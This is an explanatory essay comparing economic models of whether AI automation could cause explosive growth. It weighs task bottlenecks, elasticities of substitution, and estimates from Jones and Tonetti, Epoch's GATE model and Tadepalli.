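| All research and all production | 7.5f | 13% | 20% |

These thresholds are surprisingly low, and there is good reason to doubt them. Computers took over much research work in the twentieth century, such as calculations once done by hand, and growth did not accelerate. Either the returns in hardware are lower than 5, because chipmakers relied on discoveries from other fields, or human tasks hold research back more than an elasticity of one allows. Passing a threshold by a small margin would also accelerate growth too gradually to notice.

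In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and simulated output becomes infinite within six years. Growth also accelerates under the simplified condition, because software contributes 1.0 and everything else about 0.32, for a total of 1.32, which exceeds the threshold of one. But most of that total comes from the returns to software research, which are uncertain, and if they were below about 0.68, the total would fall below one. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances quickly enough.

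### Evidence from AI research itself

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a more recent estimate of the returns to software research. Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers. This would require AI to do a growing share of research tasks and to get more research out of each unit of computing, with both improving fast enough. If AI takes on more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work. Efficiency gains alone would leave progress limited by the tasks that humans still do.

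For the range of tasks, Tadepalli uses data from the evaluation organization METR on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this trend with an estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks, and gets returns of 3.45, where anything above 1 is enough.

Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. The computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while staff at leading AI companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli also collects other estimates, which range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

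When Tadepalli drew all inputs at random from their plausible ranges, AI progress kept accelerating in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that this share depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence, so it is not a probability. Almost half of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress.

The ratio of 1.07 may well be too high, because it counts only people as research input. AI companies have also used increasing amounts of computing for experiments. If that produced part of the efficiency gains, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the ratio implies. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out computing for experiments and for training. In the economy-wide loop, however, the stock of chips can grow, since higher output pays for more of them.

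AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research, but Tadepalli points out that each publishes different statistics, and it is unclear which of them matter for the loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that AI progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, although one of its four measures shows no speed-up. But in the same few months, developers began using more computing power to run their models and more reinforcement learning to train them, which could explain the faster progress even if AI had contributed nothing to the research.

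## Does AI have to replace all labor? The dispute over bottleneck tasks

The case for explosive growth is simplest if AI can do everything that people do. But AI may learn to do most work and not all of it, and production may still require the rest. Tasks that production requires and machines do not yet perform are called bottleneck tasks. Economists who expect slow change base much of their argument on them. Epoch AI's simulations suggest that growth could speed up enormously even while many bottleneck tasks remain.

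### Why output stays finite

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage in more than 200 years of automation. One of the Joneses is Benjamin, who reviewed Davidson's report. The other is Charles, a growth economist at Stanford. In task models like theirs, output needs many tasks, and automation means that machines take over a task from people. A simple version is

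Y = (average of X_i^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where X_i is the quantity of task i. This is the CES formula again, but σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks, not between capital and labor. When σ is below one, ρ is negative and the tasks are gross complements.

In an economy with σ = 0.5 (so ρ = −1) that does one unit each of ten equally important tasks, output is 1. If machines supply one of the tasks in unlimited amounts, output rises to 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If they supply nine that way, output rises to 10. Output becomes unlimited only when machines take over the tenth task too.

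Automating a fixed set of tasks raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, however good the machines are. For growth to accelerate and stay fast, machines have to keep taking over tasks until few or none are left for people. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and colleagues accept that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research.

The level effect can be surprisingly small. If the tasks that become unlimited account for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

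(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would therefore make the country about 2% richer, an example from Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). With σ at 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is less than 1%. They also consider all the work that people do at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. An unlimited amount of it would raise output by just under a fifth.

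### What seventy years of automation imply

To estimate how much of past US growth came from automation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know when machines took over each task. Official statistics don't record this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each sector, the tool listed at least 100 tasks that were essential both in 1950 and today and that people could in principle do. It then estimated how much of each task machines did in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

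Jones and Tonetti combined these dates with official data on productivity and incomes. They found that machines get better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people get better at theirs. They also calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87% of productivity growth in private business would have been lost. Better machines would have mattered less and less, because the tasks still done by people would have limited output.

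This result depends heavily on ChatGPT's dates, and Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' minimum advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti report no figure for lost growth in that case. The choice of σ matters less, since the loss is still at least 57% when σ is 0.1.

They simulated a future economy in which automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. For the next 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines eventually do every task or humans keep doing 3% of them forever.

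In their other simulation, the whole economy automates like the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In a talk in May 2026, Charles Jones showed a version with 13% growth in 2040. In both versions of the skeptics' fast case, growth would pass Davidson's 30% threshold before 2060, which meets the optimists' definition of explosive growth.

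Their slow case is also closer to an explosion than it looks. When the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it, their model explodes if

(0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3% > 1

Here x is the fraction of human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, and 3% is initial output growth. With σ at 0.3, x has to exceed 1.75%, and the measured rate is 1.7%. Even just below the threshold, growth would eventually approach 19% a year, though extremely slowly. ChatGPT's dates are far too rough to show which side of the threshold the economy is on, but near the threshold the acceleration takes so long that the difference hardly matters for this century.

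### Epoch's GATE model

Epoch AI got much faster growth from its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE. The model starts with spending on chips and AI research and calculates how much computing power this buys (*GATE*, 2025). It converts that computing power into a share of tasks that AI can do and a number of AI workers, which together determine output. Tasks are gross complements, with a default ρ of −0.65. AI raises output only by adding workers, since the model leaves out productivity growth from any other source.

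*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) simulates growth at different levels of automation. Growth exceeds 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and exceeds 30% a year when it can do 50–70%. The paper then adds three frictions: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors don't know how far automation can go, and displaced workers don't move to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, which is similar to the best years of the East Asian economies. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

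They do not believe the model's dates. With its default settings, it predicts 23% growth in 2027, which they call "far too aggressive to be plausible". The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project. Adding frictions on research and investors lowers this only to about 15% of world output.

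Part of the explanation is that GATE calculates what an ideal planner would invest, and by default this planner knows in advance how AI will develop, which real investors do not. But Potlogea and Ho admit they cannot fully explain the difference. The difference also weakens the growth results, because the AI workers that produce 20% growth come from this enormous investment. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be highly confident that explosive growth is either impossible or certain, which seems about as much as the model can support.

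### Why the answers differ so much

One source of disagreement is what displaced workers do. Suppose machines supply unlimited amounts of all but a share f of tasks, and ρ = −1. If nobody joins the people in the remaining tasks, and they work as before, output rises by a factor of 1/f. If the displaced workers all move into those tasks, each task has 1/f times as many workers, and output rises by a factor of 1/f². With a tenth of tasks left, output would be 10 times today's level in the first case and 100 times in the second.

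Jones's software example assumes that no workers move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, while Epoch's 2023 paper on explosive growth assumed that all of them do. The table shows how much output rises under each assumption when machines do 90% of tasks.

| Displaced workers | σ = 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | σ = 0.5 (ρ = −1) | σ = 0.61 (GATE's default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the remaining tasks | 2.7 times | 10 times | 35 times |
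| Move to the remaining tasks | 27 times | 100 times | 345 times |

The table also shows how much depends on σ. Epoch's 2023 paper took its range for σ from estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor, but Jones and Tonetti show that the two differ. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, firms use more of what machines already make and also give machines more tasks. The capital-labor elasticity includes both responses, while σ includes only the first, so σ must be lower. Jones and Tonetti are right on this point, so the bottlenecks in Epoch's paper were probably too weak.

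The share of US business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. We would expect this if computing complements other tasks. Jones's explanation is that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to "decide what matrix to invert". The falling share is good evidence that other tasks limited the gains from past computers, but weaker evidence that they will limit the gains from AI that can make some of those decisions.

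The small gains in Jones and Tonetti's examples also come from holding everything else fixed. The table below lets workers and capital adjust when computer work, which accounts for a third of GDP, becomes unlimited. It makes the generous assumption that displaced office workers move to the remaining jobs and are as good at them as the people already there. Capital then grows until its ratio to output returns to its initial level, as in the Solow model.

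| What adjusts | Gain in GDP, σ = 0.3 | Gain in GDP, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% | 50% |
| Workers | 48% | 100% |
| Workers and capital | 169% | 300% |

So even with Jones and Tonetti's own elasticity, GDP could nearly triple. This would still be a one-time rise in the level of GDP, but if it took 20 years, it would add about five percentage points a year to growth over that period.

All these gains assume unlimited machine output, which requires a lot of AI workers. Tadepalli gives a formula for the same kind of task model when the number of AI workers is limited. If σ is 0.5 and people still do a tenth of the tasks, output rises 11-fold with ten AI workers per human and 55-fold with a hundred, compared with 100-fold with an unlimited supply.

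Worker movement cannot explain the gap between the long-run simulations, because workers move in Jones and Tonetti's simulations too. The bigger difference is the speed of automation. If machines are abundant and workers move, output per person grows at roughly x/(1 − σ), where x is the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks. With σ at 0.3 and x at its historical 1.7%, growth is 2.4% a year, close to the actual US rate. For 30% growth, the human share would have to halve about every four years, or every seven with GATE's higher σ. Since 1950 it has halved about every 40. Automation would therefore have to be six to ten times as fast as it has been, and the dispute over σ changes the required speed by less than a factor of two.

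This also explains how machines can already do 81% of tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model without explosive growth, while 30% is enough for 20% growth in GATE. Jones and Tonetti's figure is a share of the tasks that existed in 1950, most of which machines took over slowly. GATE's is a share of the work people do today, and AI takes over that 30% within a few years. GATE also counts a task as automated once AI can do it, even if people still do it.

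Both models assume a speed of automation without explaining it. Jones and Tonetti take their speed from history, and GATE's comes from very uncertain guesses about how much computing each task needs.

### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

Davidson and colleagues found that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts this result with Jones and Tonetti's. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, progress can also accelerate without limit even though humans always do some of the tasks. So AI could produce explosive growth without replacing all labor, but it would have to keep replacing more of it.

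AI might not be able to keep automating tasks at the same pace. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which AI learns each task from data generated by doing it. With a fixed stock of capital, automation starts quickly and then becomes very slow. In one of the paper's numerical examples, each halving of the share of tasks done by people eventually takes 15 times as long as all the time that has passed before it. If people still did a tenth of tasks after 10 years, they would do a twentieth after about 160.

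But if output can be invested in more capital, the same model explodes at a finite date, even when tasks are strong complements. More capital means more production, which generates more data, which makes capital more productive. When human tasks are scarce, the economy also does more of them, which produces the data AI needs to learn them. This is a theoretical result that doesn't estimate when the explosion would happen. It also assumes that machines can learn every task from enough data, which anyone who thinks certain tasks will always need a person would dispute.

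In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticizes Jones and Tonetti's model for assuming that new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, although companies have a strong incentive to work on whatever is holding output back. Coey also objects that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and that its parameters come from decades before current AI existed. Coey suggests adding digital workers as well, but this would change less than it seems, because machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they are good at. The outcome depends on how soon machines become good at the remaining tasks.

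The criticism about incentives is the most convincing, because it gives a reason for bottlenecks to be removed faster than they were in the past. Coey acknowledges that such changes are much easier to suggest than to model. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) goes further and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. The models cannot determine how soon automation will come.

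*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the need for people to check AI's work might last longer than other bottlenecks, and that even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that is human oversight prevents a singularity. That 1% would rule out infinite output but not explosive growth. If σ is 0.3 and 1% of tasks remain, output could still rise about 700-fold if everyone moved into checking, enough for 25 years of growth at 30% a year. If only the existing checkers could do the work, output would rise about sevenfold, so a lasting bottleneck matters most when few people can work on it.

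### What current growth can and cannot show

In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found output and productivity growing at about their usual rates. This is already evidence against the timelines in the fast simulations. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of an economy that automates like the computer industry, growth starts above 4%. To match GATE's default forecast for 2027, growth would have to jump to 23% almost immediately.

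Ordinary growth today is much weaker evidence about growth in the 2030s and 2040s. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws the skeptical conclusion from Jones's work. Current data are consistent with that conclusion, but also with an explosion that starts later.

Figures on how many businesses use AI don't help much either, because a company counts as a user whether AI drafts a few emails or does half the work. A better guide would be how fast the human share of tasks is shrinking, and whether displaced workers are moving into the remaining tasks. Official statistics don't track that share, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate it.
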